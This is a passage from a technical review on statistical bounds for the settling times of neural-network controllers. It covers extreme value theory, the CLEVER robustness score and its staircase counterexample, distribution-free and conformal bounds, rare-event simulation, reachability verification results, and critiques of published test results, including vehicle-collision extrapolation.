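SCORE bounds V̇, which can in turn bound the settling time. Without disturbances, if V̇ is at most −g while V is between ρ₀ and ρ, V falls from ρ to ρ₀ within (ρ − ρ₀)/g. This also bounds the settling time if the inner region lies inside the settling region. The bound can be very loose. Suppose V̇ = −2V and V has to fall from 1 to 0.01. The largest V̇ is −0.02, which gives a bound of 49.5 seconds, although the fall takes only 2.3 seconds. Estimating the maximum of V̇/V instead would give 2.3 seconds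 in this example. Nobody appears to have used extreme value theory to estimate that maximum for a neural controller.

### How accurate fitted endpoints have been

A maximum can be hard to estimate even when it is known to exist. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, studied the pricing errors of a network that values stock options. The errors have a finite maximum, so the shape parameter cannot be positive, but standard estimates of it often are. Junike and Oesting therefore estimate the maximum first and use it to calculate a shape parameter that is always negative.

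In 100 test sets of 100,000 prices each, the method accurately estimated error levels exceeded by between 0.25% and 0.01% of prices. For larger errors, its estimates were unreliable because the endpoint was too uncertain. About ten prices in each test set have errors above the 0.01% level, so the estimates became unreliable within the range of the observed errors.

Ahmadian and Torfah keep sampling until the standard error of the fitted endpoint is small enough, and report an infinite endpoint if the shape is zero or positive. They tested the method on simulated chips with known maximum leakages of 7, 12 and 22 millivolts. Their estimates were 7.2, 11.4 and 21.2 millivolts, well within the allowed error of 4 millivolts, but two of the three were too low. Their standard errors rely on the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, which requires a shape above −1/2.

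### CLEVER and the staircase

The best-known dispute over fitted endpoints concerns image classifiers. Small changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and engineers want to know the size of the smallest such change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate it.

Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class exceeds its score for another class by a margin g, and the margin can change by at most L per unit of change in the image. A change smaller than g/L then cannot raise the other class's score above the correct one's. L is the largest slope of the margin near the image. To estimate it, Weng and colleagues measured the slope at 1,024 random points around the image, kept the largest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted the bounded type of extreme value distribution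 to the 500 maxima and used its endpoint as L.

A goodness-of-fit test accepted the distribution for nearly all images, but the scores could still be wrong. A score is too high if an attack fools the classifier with a smaller change. When Weng and colleagues measured changes by Euclidean distance, this happened for up to 4% of images with two large networks and for 15% to 25% with a third, Inception-v3. When they measured the largest change to any single pixel value, it never happened, but the scores were several times smaller than the changes the attacks needed.

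The study does not involve settling-time dynamics, but the geometry is similar. Its largest images have 150,528 input values, so the shape parameter for a smooth peak would be about −0.00001. Many of the networks are also piecewise linear, so their slope is constant across each piece, which SCORE's assumptions exclude.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple counterexample to CLEVER. A staircase function rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit before the image enters the network. The classifier remains just as easy to fool, but its slope is now zero almost everywhere, so every randomly sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates it as highly robust.

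A true staircase has no finite maximum slope, so it falls outside CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. This makes the maximum slope finite, but the samples still miss the ramps with probability arbitrarily close to 1. He summarized the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and added that there is no warning when CLEVER fails.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when calculating slopes, because the staircase's output is close to its input. They tested this with two kinds of preprocessing that hide slopes. For the most likely wrong class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with coarser colours and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither made the network look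 more robust.

They concluded that this remedied Goodfellow's concerns. The remedy works for a staircase that the designer knows about, but not for a narrow steep region that training happens to create. Similarly, a neural controller could have a tiny patch of starting states that settle slowly and that no run has hit, and a tail fitted to the runs would not reveal it.

### Constants for learned controllers

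*Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) uses endpoints to keep robots within a known distance of their planned path. The method learns a model of the robot's motion, a bound on the model's error and a feedback controller. It surrounds each planned path with a tube that the robot should stay inside, and accepts only plans whose tube avoids all obstacles.

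The width of the tube depends on five constants, including the largest amount by which the model's error exceeds the learned bound and the largest feedback correction per unit of deviation. Knuth and colleagues estimated each from block maxima or minima at 99% confidence. Because they used independent samples, all five estimates hold together with a confidence of 0.99⁵, or about 95%. That confidence applies to every plan within the region covered by the data, however many trips the robot makes.

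They require the fitted shape to be negative, and this check correctly rejected an earlier method on all three robots tested. The earlier method needed the largest rate at which the model's error changes from one state to another. With noisy measurements this rate has no limit, since two almost identical states can give clearly different readings. The fitted shapes were 0.62, 0.33 and 0.16. The check worked because these tails were clearly heavy, whereas a tail with a true shape of zero would pass about half the time.

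The new method kept all three robots inside their tubes in every run: 100 runs of a simulated quadrotor, 60 of a small real one and 24 of a wheeled robot. The wheeled robot never hit an obstacle in these runs, but it did in 40% of runs when the planner ignored the tube. One of the method's five constants had to be negative for the controller to work as intended, and its estimated upper limit was just below zero, at −0.0037.

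These results are good evidence for the tubes but weaker evidence for the five constants. The 184 runs followed only 48 different plans. The tubes also allow for the worst case at every moment, so they could have held even if one of the constants had been too low.

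## Bounds that need no tail model

An analyst who doesn't trust a fitted tail can still use the slowest of the same 10,000 independent simulation runs to bound the probability of a slower run, whatever the distribution of settling times.

### What N runs guarantee for any distribution

Let z be the time that a small fraction ε of all runs exceed. We do not know z, but a single run stays below it with probability 1 − ε, so N independent runs all stay below it with probability (1 − ε)^N. If at least one of the N runs reaches z, then at most a fraction ε of all runs take longer than the slowest observed run. This bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

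For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.03%. The slowest ball-and-beam run took 19.3 seconds, so we can be 95% confident that at most 3 runs in 10,000 take longer. The argument also works when settling times have ties, jumps or several separate clumps, and when some runs never settle, since those count as infinitely slow.

The drawback is that ε shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Getting it down to one in a million takes about three million runs, or 13 hours of computing for the pendulum and eight and a half days for TORA. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions safety thresholds of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. Demonstrating these at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulated items without a failure for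 the robot and about three billion simulated hours without one for the aircraft.

For less extreme levels, the analyst can use a run other than the slowest. On average, ten of 10,000 runs exceed the 1,000-run return level, and the chance that four or fewer do is 3%. The settling time of the fifth slowest run is therefore a 97% upper confidence limit for that level.

A similar argument covers future runs. If the analyst has done N runs and will do m more, all N + m runs are equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that a new run is slower than all N earlier ones is m/(N + m), or less if there can be ties. After 10,000 runs, the next 10,000 have up to a 50% chance of setting a new record, and the next 526 have up to a 5% chance. To be 95% sure that the next 10,000 runs will set no record, the analyst needs 190,000 earlier runs, which take 49 minutes to compute for the pendulum and almost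 13 hours for TORA.

These probabilities average over the random variation in both past and future runs. The share of runs that exceed the observed maximum is 1/(N + 1) on average, but there is a 5% chance that it is at least three times as large. The 95% confidence bound is therefore 3 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### The same bound in three fields

Medical statisticians call this bound the rule of three, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. The same rule gave the upper limit for the share of non-settling runs. It normally applies to an event chosen in advance, such as a run taking longer than 20 seconds to settle. By the argument above, it also holds when the time limit is the observed maximum, which the analyst learns only from the data.

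Control engineers use the scenario approach, which treats each run as a constraint in an optimisation problem. Here the problem is to find the smallest time limit that no observed run exceeds, which is the observed maximum. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the solution fails to satisfy a new run's constraint with probability at most d/(N + 1) on average, where d is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust. A single time limit has d = 1, so the bound is 1/(N + 1), as before.

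The scenario approach can also produce a limit that depends on the starting state. For example, an analyst could fit the limit a + b|θ|, where θ is the pendulum's starting angle, choosing a and b so that the limit stays above every observed run and its average is as low as possible. Fitting two parameters gives d = 2, so the average chance of a violation only doubles, to 2 in 10,001. Runs that start nearly upright may get a much tighter limit. The number of state variables does not enter the formula. *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (Akella, 2023) uses scenario bounds to verify robot controllers when the distribution of outcomes is unknown.

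The equivalent method in machine learning is conformal prediction. It adds an imaginary run with an infinite settling time to the N observed runs and uses a quantile of the enlarged sample as the limit. If the allowed chance of exceeding the limit is 1/(N + 1), the limit is the observed maximum, and for any smaller chance it is infinite.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare conformal prediction and the scenario approach with simple testing on fresh runs. The guarantees are closely related. In testing on fresh runs, the analyst fixes the time limit in advance and counts how many runs exceed it, whereas in conformal prediction the analyst fixes the allowed error rate in advance and the data determine the limit. An analyst who decides how many slow runs to ignore after sorting the times needs a bound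 that holds for every possible choice. For 10,000 runs, their formula for this case raises ε from 0.03% to 0.12%, even if the analyst ignores none. They point out that an earlier paper had missed this.

Choosing between controllers also requires more runs, but the increase is modest. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) notes that the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of controllers. Suppose an engineer tests ten controllers against a time limit fixed in advance and keeps one that never exceeds it. Showing with 95% confidence that the chosen controller exceeds the limit in at most one run in 10,000 then takes about 53,000 runs per controller, compared with 30,000 if only one controller is tested.

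### The Jeffreys test

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan used a test named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys as the baseline for some of their predictions. The analyst picks a share θ of runs that should stay within a time limit and a factor B for the strength of evidence. The test accepts the limit after K runs in a row have stayed within it, where

K ≥ ln B / (−ln θ)

With θ = 0.95 and B = 100, which Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan describe as very strong evidence, K is 90.

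The test assumes at the start that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 90 clean runs, the probability that the true share is at least 95% is 1 − 0.95⁹¹, or 99.1%, which is odds of about 105 to 1. (Strictly speaking, a Bayes factor measures how much the odds have changed. They started at 1 to 19, so the Bayes factor is actually about 2,000.)

The 95% is the share of runs that stay within the limit, not the level of confidence, although the 2024 paper calls it that. The test allows one run in 20 to take longer, which would be 500 of the next 10,000. Passing it therefore doesn't imply that the slowest of 90 runs is the worst case for the next 10,000, which have about a 99% chance of including a slower one. Using the test to show that at most one run in 10,000 exceeds the limit, with the same factor of 100, would take about 46,000 runs that all stay within the limit. It is therefore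 fairly easy for a tail model to predict the slowest of 10,000 runs better than this baseline does.

### What a tail model adds, and what it costs

With only 10,000 runs, extreme value theory can estimate the settling time that one run in 100,000 exceeds, but no method can give a useful upper limit on that time that holds for every distribution.

To see why, suppose a method could use 10,000 runs to give a valid upper limit, with 95% confidence and for any distribution, on the settling time that one run in 100,000 exceeds. Now change the controller so that slightly more than one run in 100,000 never settles and all other runs stay the same. That settling time is now infinite, so the method must give an infinite limit at least 95% of the time. But about 90% of samples of 10,000 runs contain no non-settling run, and these look exactly like samples from the original controller. The method must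 therefore give an infinite limit for about 94% of samples from the original controller, even if that controller always settles within 20 seconds.

A tail model gives a finite answer because it assumes that slow runs beyond the data follow the same pattern as the slow runs in it. The 10,000 runs cannot test that assumption, since they would probably look the same if it were false. In the earlier ball-and-beam example, the fitted tail gave a 100,000-run return level of 19.8 ± 1.3 seconds. That margin covers uncertainty in the fitted parameters but not the possibility that one run in 100,000 is slow for a completely different reason.

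Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, combine the two approaches. When the required error rate is too small for ordinary conformal prediction, they replace the infinite limit with a finite one from a GPD fitted to the largest values. Because the fitted quantile can be too low, they recommend using the upper end of its confidence interval. To limit the chance of an exceedance to one in 100,000, for example, an analyst could use the upper end of a 99.9995% confidence interval for the 200,000-run return level. This works if the interval really contains the true level that often. They note that the guarantee is only asymptotic and depends on assumptions about the tail.

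### Simulating rare slow runs directly

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rare slow runs without extrapolation. It draws the starting states and disturbances from a new distribution, chosen to produce more slow runs. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. The total weight of the slow runs, divided by the number of all runs, is an unbiased estimate of their true probability, as long as the new distribution can produce every kind of slow run that the original one can.

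The two-second push on the pendulum, for example, has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶. Suppose the simulator draws each of the push's 20 disturbances from the top twentieth of the range 80% of the time, instead of 5%. About one run in 87 then contains the whole push. Each disturbance contributes a factor of 0.05/0.8 to the weight, so the push contributes a factor of about 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying this by 1/87 gives the original probability.

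It is hard to know which disturbances to favour. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs unless the new distribution is well designed. They train neural networks to set the distribution of each disturbance based on the current state. For an inverted pendulum with a rule-based controller, the networks learned to favour disturbances that push the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. On all four systems they tested, their estimates were more accurate than those from plain simulation and existing importance sampling methods.

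*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a learned controller for a simulated four-legged robot. If such a controller failed in one run in 3,000, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 failures, or 300,000 ordinary runs. To find failures faster, a small network ranks 10,000 patches of terrain by risk, and the simulator picks the risky ones more often. Every patch keeps some chance of selection, so weighting the runs can correct the estimate for this oversampling, although a few very large weights can still make it unreliable.

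The savings can be very large when events are extremely rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that AI models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters would take rare sequences of actions. They changed the models' weights to make these sequences more common, then corrected for the change. In the settings where they could best check the estimates, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million. The models did not control physical systems, so the gain for a controller could be quite different.

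Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a guaranteed upper bound for weighted runs, which an efficient estimate alone does not provide. They draw some runs from the original distribution to keep the weights from getting too large. In a test where a car brakes behind another car, the gap between the bound and the true collision probability shrank at about 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for a bound from plain counting.

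But their formula always adds a safety margin, which is 0.17% for 10,000 runs at 95% confidence if half the runs come from the original distribution. This is almost six times the 0.03% bound that the rule of three gives for plain simulation when no run fails. The method can therefore help measure a failure rate of a few percent, but the rule of three is better for showing that failures are extremely rare.

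Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches rare runs in stages:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and keep the slowest 100.
2. Make small random changes to the starting states and disturbances of these 100 runs, and simulate the new versions. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the original probabilities, and reject any run that is faster than the slowest 10% from the previous stage.
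3. Once there are 1,000 runs again, keep the slowest 100 and repeat.

Each stage reaches runs that are ten times rarer, so six stages reach one in a million. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the event, while in plain simulation it grows with 1/p. If all the runs within each stage were independent, 6,000 runs would estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a standard error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. For TORA, the 6,000 runs would take 25 minutes and the 18 million would take more than 50 days. In practice the error is larger, because the new runs resemble the ones they came from.

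Splitting can also miss a whole group of slow runs. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when failures occur in several separate regions, the samples can get trapped in one and give an inaccurate estimate. Suppose most moderately slow pendulum runs start with a large lean, but the very slowest start from a small patch where the network behaves badly. The early stages might keep only runs with a large lean and never find the patch. Splitting works best where settling times rise gradually towards the worst cases, as they do near a basin boundary. If the patch has a sharp edge and the runs around it settle normally, the search has no gradual rise to follow.

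### Enclosing every trajectory

Reachability analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used for their proofs, starts with a whole box of states instead of sampling individual ones. It computes a set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can reach one time step later. The software first bounds the network's output over the box, then bounds the effect of that output on the physical system, and repeats this for each time step. If the set stays inside the settling region from 8 seconds onwards, every run that starts in the box, however improbable, has settled by then.

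The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact sets are too hard to compute. The excess can grow at every step until the sets are too large to prove anything. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more precise methods scale poorly with the number of state variables.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual competition in which four verification tools ran on the same hardware, on 12 systems with neural controllers. The most relevant system is CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. The task is to prove that the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds after the start.

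CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved this in 227 seconds, but only after its developers cut the starting box to 40% of its original size in each of the four dimensions. The smaller box has less than 3% of the original volume, and the pole starts within 2.3 degrees of vertical. Covering the original box would take 81 boxes of this size, or about five hours at 227 seconds each, although the proof might fail for boxes further from the target. The proof also covers only the first 10 seconds of motion, so it does not show that the pole stays balanced after that.

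| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: settle by 8 s | Proved for the smaller box, 227 s | Undecided, 6 s | No result | No result |
| Quadrotor: reach a set altitude and stay there, 5 s horizon | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No result | Undecided, 10 s |
| Single pendulum: angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Disproved, 0.03 s | Proved, 4 s |
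| TORA: all variables within ±2 for 20 s | Proved, 9 s | Proved, 3 s | No result | Proved, 66 s |

CROWN-Reach's entry for CartPole is apparently the one named "Balancing". Sasaki and colleagues suggest that CartPole is hard because its controller updates its output so often. It does so every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and each update can add to the excess. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a box 1% as wide in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume.

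The pendulum results show how much a proof depends on the exact model. Three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update continuously, and it found a starting state from which the same network is too slow.

The way engineers train a network also affects how easy it is to verify. In another task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained to be robust to uncertainty about its state. All the networks in the competition were small, with no more than about a thousand neurons.

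TORA appears in both the competition and the 2024 study of settling times, but the study's starting box is 40,000 times as large. For the competition task in the table, each of the four variables starts in a range 0.1 wide, so the box has a volume of 0.0001. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan sampled starting states from a box with a volume of 4. At about 3 seconds per competition-sized box, CROWN-Reach would take around 32 hours to cover that volume, while the 10,000 simulations took 41 minutes.

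The comparison is rough because the controllers and the tasks differ too. The competition's controller has three hidden layers, faces no disturbances, and only has to keep the system within ±2 for 20 seconds. The 2024 controller has a single hidden neuron and has to bring every variable within ±0.1 despite disturbances, and doing so took up to 113.5 seconds. A proof that the 2024 controller settles would have to follow the system for more than five times as long and end with a much smaller set of states.

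A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles without following it through time. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to serve as one and then check it over a whole region of starting states. Because the network is made of flat pieces, the software can check each piece separately, and it trains the network further on any point that fails the check. As in SCORE, the result covers trajectories that start inside a level set of the function that fits within the region, but it is a proof rather than a statistical estimate. Without disturbances, the probability that a run from those starting states fails to settle is therefore exactly zero. The proof doesn't show how long settling takes, so an analyst would still need simulations or a bound on how fast the function falls.

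## How the predictions fared in tests

A fitted tail can be wrong even when it matches the data used to fit it, so the best check is to compare its predictions with new runs. The 2024 study by Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan appears to be the only published test on the settling times of neural controllers. Other researchers have tested tail models on car collisions and on controllers that are not neural networks.

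### The three neural controllers

For each controller, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan fitted a tail and calculated the return levels for 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs. They compared each level with the slowest of that many simulated runs. The table gives all times in seconds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Ball and beam | Inverted pendulum | TORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, scale, shape | 17.1, 0.5, 0.0 | 2.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 110.2, 1.5, 0.0 |
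| Threshold | 17.5 | 2.9 | 105.1 |
| 1,000-run return level | 17.4 (17.1 to 17.7) | 3.0 (2.9 to 3.1) | 111.6 (110.8 to 113.3) |
| Slowest of 1,000 runs | 17.8, outside | 3.0 | 113.5, outside |
| 2,000-run return level | 17.8 (17.5 to 18.2) | 3.1 (3.0 to 3.2) | 112.4 (111.5 to 113.3) |
| Slowest of 2,000 runs | 17.8 | 3.0 | 113.5, outside |
| 5,000-run return level | 18.3 (17.7 to 18.8) | 3.2 (3.1 to 3.4) | 113.3 (112.1 to 114.5) |
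| Slowest of 5,000 runs | 19.3, outside | 3.3 | 113.5 |
| 10,000-run return level | 18.6 (17.9 to 19.3) | 3.3 (3.1 to 3.5) | 113.9 (112.5 to 115.3) |
| Slowest of 10,000 runs | 19.3 | 3.4 | 113.5 |

They call a prediction accurate if the slowest run falls inside the interval, and they count nine of the twelve as accurate. In their printed results, only eight are: all four for the pendulum, and two each for the ball and beam and TORA. In the other four, the slowest run exceeded the upper limit by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Every return level was within about 5% of the slowest run.

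In eight of the twelve tests, the slowest run fell inside the 95% interval. A perfect fit would probably have done no better, because the intervals are for the return levels and not for the slowest runs. If the fitted ball-and-beam tail were exactly right, the slowest of 1,000 runs would fall inside the published interval only 42% of the time. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for all twelve predictions gives an expected total of about 7.3 inside the intervals. The same calculation gives 3.6 expected misses on the slow side and 1.1 on the fast side, so the four slow misses do not suggest a biased fit.

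This also casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions, that predictions get more accurate with more runs. The intervals contained the slowest run for one of the three controllers at 1,000 runs and for all three at 10,000. But the intervals get wider as the number of runs grows, while the spread of the slowest run stays the same if the shape is zero. Even if the fit were perfect, the chance that the ball and beam's interval contains the slowest run would rise from 42% at 1,000 runs to 76% at 10,000.

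A fairer test is how often the slowest run exceeds the return level itself, which should happen about 63% of the time. The slowest run exceeded it in eight of the twelve cases, or 67%. In two others, the printed values for the slowest run and the return level are equal.

The 95% prediction bounds would have held in every case, since all twelve of the slowest times are below them. These bounds are higher than the return levels by 1.5 seconds for the ball and beam, 0.3 seconds for the pendulum and 4.5 seconds for TORA.

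### How much the twelve comparisons are worth

The twelve comparisons provide much less evidence than twelve independent tests would. The samples are nested, so the first 1,000 runs are also part of the first 2,000, and one slow run can determine the result of several comparisons. The twelve maxima take only six different values. A single TORA run of 113.5 seconds was the slowest in all four TORA samples and accounts for two of the four misses.

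Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan also do not mention keeping any controller runs out of the fit. The width of their intervals suggests that they used all 10,000. For the ball and beam, a fit to all the runs would give about the published margin of 0.7 seconds at the 10,000-run level, while a fit to only the first 1,000 would give 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, depending on where the threshold lies in the range they allow.

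If they did use all the runs, the slowest run helped determine the return level they compared it with. This comparison can reveal a poor fit, but it doesn't test how well the curve predicts new runs. A much slower run would have raised the fitted tail, and the return level with it, partly hiding the prediction error.

Besides the ball-and-beam threshold, which is probably a misprint, some of the printed figures for TORA conflict with each other. The study gives an 8.4% chance that at least one of 100 runs takes longer than 111.3 seconds. But its return level implies that one run in 1,000 takes longer than 111.6 seconds, which would make that chance at least 9.5%.

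A proper test would have been feasible. At the published speeds, a million runs would take 4.3 hours for the pendulum, 19 hours for the ball and beam and 2.8 days for TORA. The runs are independent, so the machine's 24 processor cores could have shared the work.

An analyst with a million runs could fit the tail to the first 10,000 and divide the rest into 99 batches of 10,000. If the fitted 10,000-run level is right, the slowest run should exceed it in about 63 batches, give or take five. Counting every run that exceeds the level is a more sensitive test. About 99 of the 990,000 new runs should exceed it if it is right, but about 163 would if the true ball-and-beam level were a quarter of a second higher. The same runs could also test the 100,000-run level, whereas the 2024 study made no controller predictions beyond the 10,000 runs it had already simulated.

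### Server responses and training times

One test in the study clearly separates the data used for fitting from those used for testing. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan recorded 4,419 response times from a mock social network server that applies filters to users' photos. They fitted the tail to the first 419 times and compared the resulting predictions with the next 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

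The predicted return levels were 16.0, 16.3, 16.5 and 16.9 seconds, and the slowest responses took 16.7, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.2 seconds. All four times were inside the intervals, though the first was at the upper limit. The predictions were at most 0.7 seconds too low, even though they extrapolated to almost ten times the sample size. However, the intervals were wide. The one for 4,000 responses ran from 15.4 to 18.4 seconds, while the slowest responses differed by only half a second.

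In the next test, the researchers compared the tail model with a baseline, the Jeffreys test. They timed the training of support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on two public data sets cut to five sizes each. In each of the ten cases, the Jeffreys test accepted the longest time so far as the worst case once 90 runs in a row had not exceeded it. This took between 94 and 261 runs. The researchers then fitted the tail model to the same runs and compared both predictions with the slowest of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs.

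The tail model was closer than the baseline in 25 of the 30 comparisons, but the baseline is easy to beat because it just predicts the longest settling time already observed. Even the longest time in 261 runs has only a 2.6% chance of still being the longest after 10,000 runs, so almost any rule that predicts a somewhat longer time will usually be closer. Adding 20% to the longest observed time would have beaten the baseline in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

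The sizes of the errors are better evidence for the tail model. Its error was less than half the baseline's in 22 of the 30 comparisons, while the 20% rule's error was that small in only ten. For 10,000 runs, all ten of the tail model's return levels were within 15% of the slowest run, while the baseline fell short by 3% to 51%. This is a good result for such small samples. If training times were roughly normally distributed, only 2 to 40 of them exceeded the threshold in each case.

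Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan report that the tail model's predictions were too low in 22 of the 30 comparisons. The count from their printed values is 21, because they marked one overestimate as an underestimate. Even with a correct fit, the predicted return level should be lower than the slowest run about 63% of the time, or in about 19 of 30 comparisons, so most of the underestimates are expected.

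The tail model did worse on four other training algorithms: logistic regression, decision trees, linear discriminant analysis and Gaussian processes. Each run trained a model on randomly generated data with random settings. The reported count is eight accurate predictions out of 14, or 57%, but the printed decision-tree results show that only six were accurate. For example, the slowest of 2,000 decision-tree runs took 54.9 seconds, but the predicted interval ended at 54.7. As with the controllers, whenever a prediction missed, the slowest run took longer than predicted.

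Logistic regression had the largest miss. One of the first 1,000 runs took 26.8 seconds, although the interval for the 1,000-run level ended at 11.8 seconds. The fitted tail still allows for such a run. If we extend the pattern of the published return levels, about one run in 18,000 takes that long, so the chance of one in 1,000 runs is between 5% and 6%. The 95% prediction bound for 1,000 runs would have been about 28 seconds. But the fit probably included this slow run, which may be one reason its tail is so heavy.

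The study concludes that extreme value theory works better for controllers than for training. This may well be true, but the share of accurate predictions is not a fair way to compare the two. Even if the fit for logistic regression were exactly right, the slowest of 1,000 runs would fall inside the interval only about a third of the time.

### From near-collisions to collisions

Car safety researchers have a harder task, because their samples usually contain no collisions. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) describes a series of studies from 2016 and 2017 that estimated how often cars hit the vehicle in front. The largest data set covered about 250,000 km driven by trained test drivers, mainly in Germany and Sweden.

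For every moment of driving, they calculated the brake threat number, which is the deceleration a car needs to avoid hitting the vehicle in front divided by the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. They kept about 130,000 peaks, at least 30 seconds apart so that no incident counted twice, and checked the 1,400 most extreme on video. They then fitted a GPD to the peaks above a threshold and calculated how far a car would travel, on average, before a peak reached 1.

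Nilsson and colleagues took a figure for comparison from German crash statistics. Drivers in Germany covered about 740 billion km in 2014 and had 2.4 million accidents, of which about 16% were rear-end collisions, or one for every 1.93 million km driven. The researchers doubled this distance to 3.85 million km because a car causes only about half of the collisions it is involved in. The doubling appears to be a mistake, because the statistics already count each collision only once. If one car causes each collision, an average car causes one every 1.93 million km, which is about eight times the distance in the sample.

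The parameter-stability plot suggested three possible thresholds. A threshold of 0.206 gave an estimate of one collision every 1.5 million km, 0.26 gave one every 5.7 million km, and 0.351 gave less than one every 10 billion km. All three 90% intervals contained 3.85 million km, which Nilsson and colleagues regard as support for the method. The corrected figure of 1.93 million km falls within the first two intervals but not the third, which started at 2.8 million km. Because the three estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,000, this was not a demanding test. The crash statistics also describe average drivers, and trained test drivers probably have fewer collisions.

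They suggest that the tail mixes two kinds of behaviour. Drivers often let moderately threatening situations develop but react strongly before a situation becomes critical, so the most extreme peaks were lower than one would expect from the moderate ones. A neural controller could produce a similar mixture if, for example, it pushes gently at small angles and at full strength at large ones.

Engineers can run into the same problem if they ask how often a system misses a deadline, rather than what settling time it exceeds once in a given number of runs. In the earlier ball-and-beam example, 5% of runs exceed 15.5 seconds and the scale is 0.5 seconds. With shapes of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, the 100,000-run return level is 18.4, 19.8 and 22.2 seconds, a fairly narrow range. But the same shapes imply that the system misses a 20-second deadline once in 200 billion runs, once in 160,000 or once in 12,000.

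The choice of measurement mattered even more than the threshold. Nilsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the time to collision, which is the time until the cars would touch if their accelerations stayed the same. The fitted shape parameter was between −0.17 and −0.19, and the tail ended before the time to collision reached zero, so the fit implied that the cars would never have a rear-end collision.

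Most of the shortest times to collision came from slow traffic, where a car can stop almost immediately, so a short time is not very dangerous. At high speed the same time could be critical. A tail model can predict collisions only if equal values of the measurement mean roughly equal danger. Settling times don't have this problem because they are what the engineer wants to predict.

They also estimated how much driving the method saves. One fit, with a high threshold of 0.337, gave a 95% lower confidence limit of 3.74 million km on the average distance between collisions. Reaching the same limit with the rule of three would take 11.2 million km without a collision, or 45 times the distance in the sample. With a threshold of 0.26, the limit was only 830,000 km, for which the rule of three would need 2.5 million km without a collision, or ten times the distance in the sample. Both savings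 depend on the tail model being right all the way up to a collision.

Three automatic rules for choosing the threshold gave 0.17, 0.19 and 0.337 for the same data, so such rules do not settle which threshold to use. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold by optimising several criteria together. They applied this method to brake threat numbers from Volvo field data and estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. A systematic rule makes the results easier to reproduce, but the analyst should still report how much the results change with other plausible thresholds.

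Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* used the brake threat number to compare human drivers with ACC, which automatically keeps a car's distance from the one in front. The estimated risk was higher with ACC. Morando attributes this to the sample's human drivers, who were cautious and may not have been typical of real traffic.

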